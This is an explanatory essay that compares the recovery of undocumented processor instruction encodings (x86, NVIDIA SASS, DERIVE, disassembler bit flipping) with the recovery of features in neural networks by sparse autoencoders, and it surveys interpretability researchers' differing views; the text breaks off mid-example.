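# Why undocumented instruction sets can be recovered, and what neural feature recovery lacks

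## Two recovery problems: machine instructions and neural features

Reverse engineering means finding out how something works by studying the thing itself, usually because the maker's documents are missing, incomplete or secret. Engineers have done this many times with processors. Every processor has an instruction set, the list of operations it can execute and the bit patterns that encode them, and makers do not always publish all of it. Engineers have recovered unpublished instructions for NVIDIA's graphics processors, a matrix unit in Apple's chips and ordinary Intel processors, and in several of these cases software did most of the recovery.

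Machine-learning researchers have a problem that looks similar. A trained neural network computes with long lists of numbers, and they want to know which properties of the input, called features, those numbers represent. Since about 2023 their chief tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the internal numbers of the first one. It produces many candidate features. But nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot compare the candidates with them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) identifies this as a key obstacle to improving sparse autoencoders.

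### Instructions and their encoding

The definition of an instruction set in NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* has four parts: which instructions a processor can execute, their format, their behaviour and their binary encoding. A short example from x86-64, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers, shows all four:

```
00000000 11011000     ADD AL, BL
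00000000 110bb0aa     the same string with its operand fields marked
```

A register is a small store inside the processor, and AL and BL are two one-byte registers. The instruction adds the number in BL to the number in AL and leaves the sum in AL. *libLISA* (Craaijo, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2024) uses this string as its worked example. Four of its sixteen bits are operand bits, which specify what the operation works on. The field aa specifies the register that receives the sum: 00 stands for register A, 01 for register C. The field bb specifies the register that supplies the other number, here 11 for B. Changing the last bit of the string from 0 to 1 makes the processor add BL to CL instead.

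The other twelve bits stay the same whichever registers the programmer chooses. They form the opcode, the part that specifies which operation the processor performs. Where the opcode ends is partly a convention. In *Decoding CUDA Binary*, a 2019 paper on NVIDIA's chips, Hayes, Hua and colleagues count any bits that indicate an operand's type as part of the opcode, so they treat adding two registers and adding a constant to a register as different operations.

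The encoding is the rule that maps an operation and its operands to bits. An assembler is a program that uses this rule to turn `ADD AL, BL` into its sixteen bits, and a disassembler uses it to recover the instruction from the bits.

Someone who has the encoding still lacks the behaviour. Even this simple instruction has several effects. Four of them, with $x$ in AL and $y$ in BL beforehand, are

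$$\text{AL} \leftarrow (x+y) \bmod 256, \qquad \text{RIP} \leftarrow \text{RIP} + 2,$$
$$\text{CF} \leftarrow [\,x+y > 255\,], \qquad \text{ZF} \leftarrow [\,(x+y) \bmod 256 = 0\,].$$

RIP holds the address of the next instruction, and it increases by two because this instruction is two bytes long. CF and ZF are one-bit flags, and each becomes 1 when its condition in brackets is true. If AL holds 200 and BL holds 100, the processor sets AL to 44 and CF to 1.

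Other encodings distribute their bits differently. An x86-64 instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long. On NVIDIA's Turing generation, every instruction is 16 bytes long. Drawing on earlier reverse engineering, *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026) divides these 128 bits into 12 for the opcode, 80 for operands and modifiers, 24 for scheduling, 4 for a condition that can switch the instruction off, and 8 that do nothing. A modifier is an option on an operation. For example, one two-bit modifier determines whether a logical instruction performs AND, OR or XOR.

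### Why a maker leaves instructions undocumented

NVIDIA does document one instruction set, PTX, but it is for a virtual processor, not a physical chip. NVIDIA's compiler translates a program into PTX. Then either a second tool or, when the program runs, the graphics driver translates the PTX into native code for the actual chip. Native instruction sets differ between generations and sometimes between products of the same generation, which NVIDIA cites as one reason for having PTX. A program that includes PTX can run on chips that did not exist when the program was compiled.

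The readable form of the native code is called SASS. Wan and colleagues found that its official documentation lists the opcodes with a brief description of each but omits instruction formats, operand use and side effects. Apple has disclosed even less about AMX, the matrix unit in its chips. Zhou (2025) writes in *Performance Analysis of the Apple AMX Matrix Accelerator* that Apple hides the unit behind libraries of ready-made routines such as Accelerate, which programmers call without seeing an AMX instruction.

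NVIDIA explains why PTX exists but not why the native encodings stay unpublished, so the motive has to be inferred. A plausible motive is the freedom to change the hardware. Suppliers usually treat documentation as a commitment to users, and a company that has committed only to PTX can redesign the native encodings with each generation.

Undocumented instructions also exist in instruction sets with extensive manuals. In *Breaking the x86 ISA*, Domas (2017) ran a search program on dozens of x86 processors and found bit patterns that execute although Intel's opcode tables omit them. Intel later listed some of these as reserved instructions that do nothing, presumably to keep the space free for future ones. On some 1970s chips, nobody had planned the extra instructions. Transistors were scarce, so designers left out the circuits that would have rejected invalid codes, and those codes still had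 effects when the chip ran them.

### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector, called the layer's activation for that input. In a language model, the vector has hundreds or thousands of entries.

The usual working definition of a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. "The text is about a dog" might be one. This definition is disputed. In his 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which likens a network to a compiled program, Olah admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find. If a feature has to be something a person can put into words, the definition excludes features that people do not understand. If any function of the input counts, an arbitrary mixture of "car"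 and "cat" is as good a feature as "car", and Olah thinks there is an important difference between the two. He prefers to define features as whatever independent units a representation decomposes into, but concedes that this is fuzzier. He also tentatively suggests that features are the things to which a network would ideally give a neuron each, if it had enough neurons.

The idea of directions has a simple formula behind it. Suppose there are $N$ features, and give feature $i$ a direction $\mathbf d_i$ of length 1 and a strength $c_i$, which is zero when the feature is absent. Then the activation is

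$$\mathbf a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbf d_i + \mathbf b,$$

where $\mathbf b$ is a constant offset. That real networks represent concepts in this way is the linear representation hypothesis, and it remains a hypothesis.

If there were no more features than dimensions, all the directions could stand at right angles to each other, and anyone who knew them could read off each strength without interference from the rest. Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, by directions that are not orthogonal. Three features in a plane are enough to show it:

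```
    d2
      \
       \
        o--------- d1
       /
      /
    d3
```

The three directions are 120 degrees apart: $\mathbf d_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $\mathbf d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, leaving out the offset to keep the numbers simple. With only feature 1 active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative ones to zero gives the right answer. With features 1 and 2 both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right two features show up at half their strength. With all three active at strength 1, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. The arrangement works only when few features are active at a time, a condition researchers call sparsity.

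Many directions can fit into a high-dimensional space with less overlap than in a plane. The typical overlap between two random directions shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions it is about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the picture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fit 16,384 directions into 768 dimensions, and a direction's largest overlap with any other averages only about 0.15.

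### Sparse autoencoders and what they recover

To recover features, a researcher has to run the formula backwards, starting from a large collection of activations and knowing neither the directions nor the strengths. The general name for the task is sparse dictionary learning: find a set of directions such that each data vector is a combination of only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that does this for another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf a$ into a vector $\mathbf f$ of candidate strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from $\mathbf f$:

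$$\mathbf f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf a - \mathbf b_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$
$$\hat{\mathbf a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf f + \mathbf b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf b$. The function $\sigma$ is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Each entry of $\mathbf f$ belongs to one latent, the SAE's candidate for a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that goes with it. Training minimises the loss

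$$\mathcal L = \lVert \mathbf a - \hat{\mathbf a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal S(\mathbf f).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes having many latents active, and in the standard version it is the sum of the absolute values in $\mathbf f$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and instead keep only the $k$ largest latents on each input. Many designs also add a term that discourages latents from becoming permanently inactive.

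The sparsity penalty can favour a feature's true direction when reconstruction error does not. Suppose an SAE has four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. Together they can rebuild every point of the plane exactly, so the reconstruction error is zero. But representing feature 2 on its own takes two latents, "left" at 0.5 and "up" at 0.87, for a total penalty of 1.37. A single latent along $\mathbf d_2$ would also reconstruct it exactly, with a penalty of 1.

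Researchers describe a trained SAE chiefly by two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input (where the true features are known, their average number has the same name). Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert \mathbf a - \hat{\mathbf a}\rVert_2^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf a)}.$$

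Anyone can compute both without knowing a single true feature, which makes them convenient and also means that neither measures recovery.

Measuring recovery takes true directions to compare with, so researchers use planted features, which the experimenter has built into the data or the network. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is just the dot product and equals 1 when two directions coincide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares each true feature with its nearest latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are stricter. They pair latents $\mathbf w_j$ with features $\mathbf d_i$ one to one, so that one latent cannot take the credit for two features, choose the pairing with the highest total similarity, and average over the pairs:

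$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(M,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairing}} \lvert \mathbf w_j^{\top} \mathbf d_i \rvert,$$

where $M$ is the number of latents. They also treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector of its best-matching feature and count its false alarms and misses, since a latent can point the right way and still fire on the wrong inputs. Full recovery would look like the artificial SAE in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which has true directions and true strengths written into it and so scores 1.0 on both measures by construction.

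An SAE can do far better at reconstruction than at recovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three SAE designs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 planted features. For a real language model, researchers have no $\mathbf d_i$ to put into the formula, so they rely on indirect tests, such as whether a few latents can predict a labelled property of the text, or whether a second language model can describe what a latent responds to.

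Even unlimited data may not determine what the features are. The hidden units are identifiable if the data determine them uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as order and scale (doubling a direction and halving its strengths leaves the data unchanged). In the plane, suppose that features 1 and 2 only ever fire together, at equal strength. Their sum always points opposite to $\mathbf d_3$. One latent in that direction reconstructs their sum exactly at half the penalty of two separate latents, and no number of further examples would reveal that there were two features.

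### Three kinds of check and four conditions

A behavioural oracle is something a researcher can run to learn what a given input does, such as the processor itself. Wan and colleagues used the chip to confirm that NVIDIA's instruction `IMAD R0, R7, R0, R4` multiplies R7 by R0, adds R4 and puts the result in R0. They paused the program just before the instruction, wrote chosen values into the three registers, let the chip execute one step and read R0. If R7, R0 and R4 hold 3, 5 and 2, R0 should then hold 17 if the guess is right. This method reveals only the effects that the observer records. The tool of Craaijo and colleagues does not record the contents of caches, so it cannot distinguish an instruction that flushes a cache from one that does nothing. A neural network is also a behavioural oracle, since anyone who has the network can feed it an input and observe the output.

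A translation oracle returns the human-readable name of a code. NVIDIA ships a disassembler that turns native binary code into SASS, such as `IADD` followed by a list of registers, though Hayes and colleagues found no NVIDIA tool that does the reverse. The disassembler's output helps a great deal in working out the encoding, but it tells a person who has never heard of `IADD` very little about what the instruction does. The translation can also be wrong. Domas found that when a particular prefix byte comes before certain jump instructions on Intel processors in 64-bit mode, most disassemblers read the operand as two bytes long, although the processor reads four.

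Planted features come with an answer key, a complete list of the correct units, known because somebody put them there. Craaijo and colleagues stress that no such ground truth exists for x86-64. Intel's manuals run to roughly 4,700 pages and have a reputation for errors. So they checked their list of instructions against those in ordinary compiled programs, and the behaviour they had inferred against an earlier, partly handmade model.

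The comparison between instructions and features turns on four conditions:

1. A discrete and compositional code consists of separate symbols, and a fixed rule builds the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts.
2. An executable oracle lets a researcher test a guess about a unit by running something.
3. Designed intent means that somebody chose the units for a purpose before anyone tried to recover them.
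4. A finite set of operations gives the search an end, so that a list of the units can in principle be complete.

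## Three views on whether features can be recovered as instructions were

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks. Researchers in the field disagree about what past success in reverse engineering software implies for their own work. Some think they face a harder form of the same task. Others doubt that a trained network contains anything like code. Still others want to build networks that meet the conditions for recovery that current networks lack. Several of the researchers below hold parts of two views, and none thinks the work should stop.

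### The same kind of task

Olah begins with the fact that, for both programs and networks, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the input. A text of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{470}$ forms, so nobody will understand a language model by tabulating what it does. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible inputs, but an engineer can read the code, which may cover all of them in a few lines. Olah argues that a network's parameters can serve the same purpose, because they too are "a finite description". A network may have hundreds of billions of parameters, but operating systems are also large, and reverse engineers often eventually understand them.

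Reading code requires knowing what it operates on. The statement `y = x + 5` means little to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, and a reverse engineer usually has no names to go by. Olah thinks the problem is harder still, because memory is one long row of bytes and the engineer has to decide where each variable begins and ends before asking what it means. He finds the thought of a program whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables "terrifying". An activation poses almost the same problem, since it is a long vector that the researcher must divide into parts that make sense separately. Olah concludes that finding such parts is arguably the central task of interpretability.

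Software engineers get some help from the hardware, because processors operate on bytes, which encourages compilers and programmers to let each byte represent one thing. Olah sees a parallel in activation functions such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately and so encourage features to line up with neurons. This helps only partly, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares how programs and neural networks are made. Developers write a design and then source code, which a compiler turns into a binary. Training goes from an objective to parameters with no source code in between, and he describes the field's goal as turning those parameters into something like source code. He suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, though he admits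 to knowing little about reverse engineering ordinary software. Interpretability might then be "merely very hard but not impossible". But he thinks much of the field's success depends on dealing with superposition. Until researchers understand it, he says, a network may always have behaviours that nobody knows about.

Finiteness alone does not show that a network can be understood. A table of a billion random numbers is also finite, but it almost certainly has no shorter description. People can understand an operating system because other people built it from parts that they named, reused and kept separate. Olah's case therefore also depends on the premise that training produces similar structure without anyone intending it. He does offer examples, such as a car detector in an image network that responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

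### No code to recover

The doubters also start from the missing source code but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, that recent AI capabilities "are not designed by humans". Developers design the training process, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

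This matters because design makes guessing easier. An engineer who opens an unknown processor can assume that it has an instruction for addition, since practically every designer includes one. Nobody can assume much about a network. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network trained on modular addition, where sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. A person would add and then carry, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

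The review also finds no satisfying formal definition of a feature. Without one, nobody can tell when a list of features is complete. The review leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful. It also notes that the latents an SAE finds depend on its training data, which is awkward for a method meant to find a network's fundamental units.

Sharkey and colleagues still think reverse engineering is necessary, because networks may work with concepts people have never had. They recommend breaking the system into parts, guessing what each part does, and then testing the guess. This procedure would suit an engine or a piece of software equally well.

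Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer to the strong form of the doubt in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why their team was giving SAEs lower priority. Their immediate reason was that detectors of harmful chatbot requests built on a few SAE latents did worse on unfamiliar data than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. They also raised a more basic problem, which is that researchers have no "true" features to compare SAEs with. Smith and colleagues thought that current SAEs were far from capturing the canonical set of concepts one might hope to find inside the model, and added that "it is unclear to us if such “true concepts” even exist".

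Smith and colleagues' own result shows why the question is hard to settle, because it has two possible explanations and they mention both without choosing. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE was right not to find one and the probe had combined many concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the SAE missed it.

The team later gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete reverse engineering as "far out of reach". It lists obstacles including superposition across layers, persistent reconstruction errors, and self-repair, where a network compensates for a part that a researcher has disabled and so spoils the experiment. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports that SAEs remain good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers do not know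 what is going on in a model, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

Google DeepMind's main complaint is that the work has produced too little for the effort invested, which could be true even if every network had a definite set of features. The team's change of direction is therefore not a finding that networks have no code. The team cannot rule out that more time and investment would achieve the ambitious goal, which it calls "one bet among several".

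### Building the missing conditions

If trained networks lack what made instruction recovery feasible, researchers can try to supply it. They can make a system whose contents they know, either by planting features in it or by compiling a known program into its weights. They can also train the network to be interpretable.

In his talk, Olah says that when someone asks him what a feature is, the best explanation he can give is a toy problem with planted features, meaning features the experimenter has chosen. Researchers can also check the features a method recovers against the planted ones, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For large models, Google DeepMind recommends a looser version, in which some researchers train a known behaviour into a model, such as pursuing a hidden goal, and others try to discover it.

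The case for legible training starts from the slow progress in untangling ordinary networks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explores training untangled networks instead. The researchers forced the vast majority of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to at most a few dozen others rather than thousands. Sharkey and colleagues discuss forcing the activations themselves into a discrete code during training, which would impose the first of the four conditions.

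*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, makes the most hopeful case. It argues that studying a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018, would teach researchers a great deal about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He accepts that full understanding may turn out to be impossible, and that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest available measures. He finds the zero scores encouraging because they leave so much room for improvement that researchers can still use the measures to track progress.

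A reader commented under the essay that full understanding is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it in mind. This objection would stand even if every feature were well defined. A person can look up one instruction in Intel's manuals and ignore the rest, but the reader argues that answering even one question about a network with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else.

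The more immediate worry is that these methods may take too much compute or reduce performance. OpenAI calls its approach a very ambitious bet and concedes that its sparse models are far smaller than the most capable ones, inefficient to train, and still largely uninterpreted. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the largest models. According to Sharkey and colleagues, many attempts to encourage interpretable activations have reduced performance, and superposition has returned anyway.

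Planting and legible training also have different benefits, which are easy to confuse. A planted system has an answer key but is artificial, while a sparse network trained on real text is a real language model, though a small one without an answer key. Neither method directly explains the models that companies already use, although OpenAI hopes to eventually extract sparse circuits from ordinary networks.

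### What corresponds to what

The comparison between features and instructions has so far gone unexamined. Olah makes a different one, in a table that pairs the parts of a program with the parts of a network. The last column here is not in his table. It shows what someone who has the network's files knows at the start.

| Ordinary program | Neural network | Known at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Program binary | Parameters | Yes |
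| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture | Yes |
| Program state or memory | Activations | Yes, by running the network |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | Neurons yes, features no |

In this table, features correspond to variables, not opcodes. The architecture corresponds to the processor, and its instruction set is a short list of operations such as multiplying a vector by a matrix, adding two vectors, and replacing negative numbers with zero (ReLU). These operations are already documented, because people had to specify them to build the network. Wan and colleagues had to run NVIDIA's `IMAD` instruction to confirm what it does, but nobody has to do that with ReLU. The engineers who worked out the instruction sets of undocumented chips therefore solved a problem that interpretability researchers do not have.

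The objection seems right to me as far as it goes. The chip engineers were recovering a language, while interpretability researchers already know the language and are trying to understand one enormous program written in it. So we can't conclude that networks are unusually opaque just because engineers can recover instruction sets and nobody has recovered the features of a language model.

Olah's usage varies a little, since in his talk he also calls the weights the "assembly instructions" of the network. Taken literally, this makes each weight an instruction to multiply input $i$ by $w$ and add the result to output $j$. The opcode is always the same, the operands are $i$, $j$ and $w$, and the encoding is fully known. The researcher still doesn't know the meaning of the locations that the instruction reads from and writes to.

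The three features in a plane from the previous section show the difficulty. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights are −0.5 and 0.87, the components of $\mathbf d_2$. When only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87), and the two weights contribute 0.25 and 0.76. When only feature 3 is active, at the same strength, the activation is (−0.5, −0.87), and they contribute 0.25 and −0.76. The first weight contributes the same amount in both cases, so nobody could tell from that weight alone which feature the neuron detects. The sum of the two contributions distinguishes the features, since it is about 1 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3.

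The four conditions still apply after this correction, because they concern the recovery of hidden units in general. The correction changes the track record in software with which SAEs can fairly be compared.

### Variable recovery in stripped binaries

A stripped binary is an executable program without its variable names, function names and debugging information, and it is often all that security analysts have. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to recover variable types from such files, for instance whether a value is an integer, a memory address or part of a larger structure.

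Compilation destroys much of this information. The compiler puts a source code variable in a register, a position on the stack (a program's working memory) or some other memory address. One register may hold an address at the start of a function and an integer at the end. Some compilers measure stack positions from a pointer that moves as the program runs, so the same variable can appear at offset 16 and later at offset 24.

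Zheng and colleagues illustrate the result with a structure called `Point`, which has two integer fields, x and y. Setting y to 4 compiles to `movl $4, 4(%rax)`, which stores the number 4 four bytes past the address held in a register. An analyst can't tell from this instruction alone whether that location is a field of a structure, an element of an array or something else. Hex-Rays, a well-known tool for translating machine code into readable source-like code (a decompiler), splits the structure into two unrelated variables, so an analyst who trusted its output would miscount the units.

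Language models did poorly in recent tests of restoring missing variable names. In *REBENCH*, Won, Ma and Jin (2026) tested seven openly available models and gave credit for synonyms. Their F1 score combines the share of guesses that are correct with the share of true names that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. On programs for 64-bit desktop processors, compiled without optimisation, five of the seven models scored above 0.1. With optimisation, all seven scored around 0.05.

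These were models of 13 to 15 billion parameters from 2023 to 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better. Recovering names is also a hard test, because the stripped file no longer contains them. Won and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two developers independently choose the same name for an identical function only 6.9 per cent of the time.

Layout is a fairer target, because the program still has to use it. *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the fields of data structures by having a language model guess a layout and then testing the guess. The system builds one input that fits the guess and another in which one field has a different type of the same width, such as an address in place of a 64-bit integer. It runs the function on both and compares how far each run gets and how the program uses the field. If the program uses the value as a memory address, the field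 is probably an address. If the run ends before the program touches the field, the test doesn't settle the field's type. The system repeats this up to 20 times for each function, starting with the field whose type is least certain, and shares its findings between functions.

The table gives its accuracy on RealType, a benchmark compiled at four levels of optimisation, and on a set of Windows services that accept calls from other programs.

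| Version of the system | RealType | Windows services |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.85% | 35.6% |
| Without shared knowledge between functions | 41.03% | 10.0% |
| Without execution tests | 19.28% | 9.2% |

On the nearer comparison, software engineers have only partly solved the problem. Without running the program, accuracy falls by about two thirds on RealType and by nearly three quarters on the Windows services. Won and colleagues compile their test programs twice, keep the names in one copy and strip them from the other, and then use the first copy to check the answers. SAE researchers can't check their answers this way because a language model has no unstripped copy.

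### Decomposing weights instead of activations

The tools for stripped binaries identify a variable largely from the instructions that use it. An SAE receives only activations, which in Olah's table correspond to the contents of memory, and none of the instructions. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the basic limits of SAEs, because an SAE describes the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves.

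Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead, which brings it closer to recovering instructions. An early version appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) states three requirements: the components must add up to the original weights, the network must need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each must be as simple as possible. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces $\mathbf u \mathbf v^{\top}$. Given an activation $\mathbf a$, one piece computes $(\mathbf v^{\top}\mathbf a)\,\mathbf u$, so it reads the strength along direction $\mathbf v$ and writes a proportional amount along direction $\mathbf u$. This is much like an instruction with a source and a destination, except that the method has to discover both directions, whereas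 a single weight only links one coordinate to another. To find which pieces an input needs, the researchers switch off the others, wholly or partly, in whatever combination damages the output most. They have done this only for a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The instructions they seek also belong to one program and are not a general instruction set. Bushnaq and colleagues regard components that meet all their requirements as strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that this depends on accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

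### Where the views part

The first of the three points in dispute is whether a network holds a finite, discrete code. Olah's position depends on activations dividing into parts that people can understand separately. Sharkey and colleagues leave this open, and the reader who replied to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* would say that even a real code could be too detailed for anyone to master. The advocates of legible training would rather impose a simpler code than wait to find one.

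A second disagreement is about whether a network has units comparable to those an engineer designs. All sides agree that nobody designed the features of a language model, but they dispute whether training still produces units definite enough that researchers using different data and methods would find the same ones. This question does not arise for planted features, because the experimenter designed them.

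The views also differ on what can confirm a guess. Researchers can run a network as easily as a processor, and those who see the two tasks as alike expect such experiments to expose wrong guesses. But when the SAE of Smith and colleagues failed to find a latent for harmful intent, they could not tell from the experiment whether the SAE had missed a feature or the model had no such feature. An answer key listing the model's features would have settled the question, but so far researchers have such keys only for what they planted themselves.

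## Recovering an instruction encoding from an assembler or disassembler

Engineers who want an instruction encoding often already have an assembler that uses it. The assembler must contain the encoding rule to turn instructions into bits, so anyone who can run it can work out the rule from its output. *Reverse-Engineering Instruction Encodings* (Hsieh, Engler and Back, 2001) describes a tool called DERIVE that does this almost automatically. The user lists the instruction names and states whether each operand is a register, a constant or a jump target. DERIVE then writes many versions of each instruction, runs them through the assembler and compares the bits.

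Hsieh and colleagues worked on processors that had published manuals. They wanted to spare programmers the tedious, error-prone job of copying field positions out of those manuals by hand. DERIVE therefore shows how to solve for an encoding, but it did not uncover an undocumented one.

### Solving for one field at a time

The instruction `and` on SPARC, a processor family from Sun, combines two registers bit by bit and stores the result in a third. To find the bits that specify the third register, DERIVE keeps the first two operands fixed and runs through all 32 registers for the last one:

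```
and %g7, %g6, %g0     8009c006
and %g7, %g6, %g1     8209c006
and %g7, %g6, %g2     8409c006
and %g7, %g6, %g3     8609c006
...
and %g7, %g6, %o0     9009c006
```

The right-hand column is the 32-bit instruction in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits. Only the first two digits change. Across all 32 registers, only bits 25 to 29 change, counting from 0 on the right, so they hold the third operand. They contain 0 for `%g0`, 1 for `%g1` and 8 for `%o0`. The same procedure locates the first operand in bits 14 to 18 and the second in bits 0 to 4. Removing all three operands leaves 80080000, the opcode of `and`.

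Trying every value works for 32 registers but not for a 32-bit constant, which has over four billion possible values. For each possible length of the constant, DERIVE assembles the instruction with two values that both start with 1 and have opposite bits everywhere else, such as 1010 and 1101. The bits that differ between the two results belong to the constant, and DERIVE assumes that its top bit is right next to them. Jumps need a different test because some instruction sets store the target's address and others store the distance to it. DERIVE assembles two consecutive jumps to the same target. Their bits are identical if the instruction stores an address and differ if it stores a distance.

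The method is fast because the fields are usually independent. Three register operands with 32 possible values each take about 96 trials when each can be solved separately, but 32,768 when every combination has to be tried. DERIVE has to search the combinations for some ARM instructions because their fields constrain each other, for instance when two registers must differ. This accounts for much of the difference in running time between ARM and the four processors above it in the table.

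| Processor family | Running time in minutes | Instructions solved |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS | 2.5 | All |
| PowerPC | 4.8 | All |
| SPARC | 4.8 | All |
| Alpha | 6.3 | All |
| ARM | 43 | Almost all |
| x86 | 240 | Almost all |

DERIVE needed some help from the user to reach "all". On PowerPC, the user had to supply rules about which registers may appear together. On x86, the user had to supply a formula for one number that the processor stores as its logarithm. DERIVE could not handle some of the remaining instructions because their constants are split into non-adjacent pieces.

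DERIVE also inherits the assembler's faults. Hsieh and colleagues found that the GNU assembler silently cut off the top bits of long addresses on MIPS and accepted some constants that were too large on SPARC. The tool also exposed apparent errors in printed manuals. But the researchers checked its output against the same assembler, without needing to run the instructions on the processor, so a consistent error in the assembler could pass the check.

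### Why meaning takes longer

Collberg (1997), in *Reverse Interpretation + Mutation Analysis = Automatic Retargeting*, had already attempted the harder task of finding out what instructions do, so that a compiler could use them on a new machine. His system covered the integer instructions of SPARC, Alpha, MIPS, VAX and x86. It needed little more than the network address of a machine and the commands that start its C compiler, assembler and linker. It altered pieces of assembly code, ran them and observed how the results changed. According to Hsieh and colleagues, this took days for one instruction set, whereas DERIVE takes minutes to hours. They attribute the difference to DERIVE recovering syntax while Collberg's system recovers semantics.

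The assembler returns all 32 bits of the encoding of `and` at once, and 32 trials cover every value of a register field. But no set of tests can cover everything the instruction does, so several guesses about its behaviour can fit the results. For example, an instruction that turns 2 and 2 into 4 might add or multiply.

DERIVE avoids all of this because it doesn't depend on what `and` means. It would recover exactly the same fields if the assembler used a nonsense word for every instruction.

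### Flipping bits against NVIDIA's disassembler

NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* documents a disassembler called `cuobjdump`, but NVIDIA offers no matching assembler. Engineers therefore can't write assembly text and examine the bits it produces, as DERIVE does. Hayes and colleagues instead chose the bits and examined the disassembler's output.

They started with compiled programs from NVIDIA's samples and the Rodinia benchmarks. `cuobjdump` prints each instruction next to its binary code, so every program yields many pairs of text and bits. But ordinary programs use only some of the possible registers and options, so these pairs leave many bits unexplained.

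To fill the gaps, the researchers wrote a bit flipper. It takes a known instruction and makes copies that each differ from it in one bit, then puts the copies into an executable file and disassembles the file again. Suppose that bits 2 to 9 hold a register number and the instruction uses R9, which is 1001 in binary. Flipping bit 2 changes the text to R8, flipping bit 3 changes it to R11, and flipping bit 4 changes it to R13. Each flip shows which part of the text a bit controls. Some flips produce a different operation, and the program then flips the bits of that operation too, continuing until the results stop changing. The flipped instructions never have to run, and an engineer can use the published version of the software to recover the encoding without any NVIDIA hardware.

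A second program works out which bits belong to which part of the instruction. It starts with the broadest assumption and discards whatever later examples contradict. For an opcode, it assumes that all 64 bits belong to it, then drops every bit that differs between two instances of the same operation. For an operand, it looks for the operand's value anywhere in the instruction and records, at each starting bit, the longest stretch of bits that could hold it.

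Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with FFMA, an instruction that multiplies two floating-point numbers and adds a third. In the first instance, the first operand is R9, and the program finds 9 (1001 in binary) in three places. A matching stretch of bits can be longer than four bits, because leading zeros do not change the number. In the second instance, the first operand is R5, or 101 in binary.

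| Starting bit | Longest match after R9 | Longest match after R5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 19 | 5 | 0 |
| 59 | 4 | 0 |

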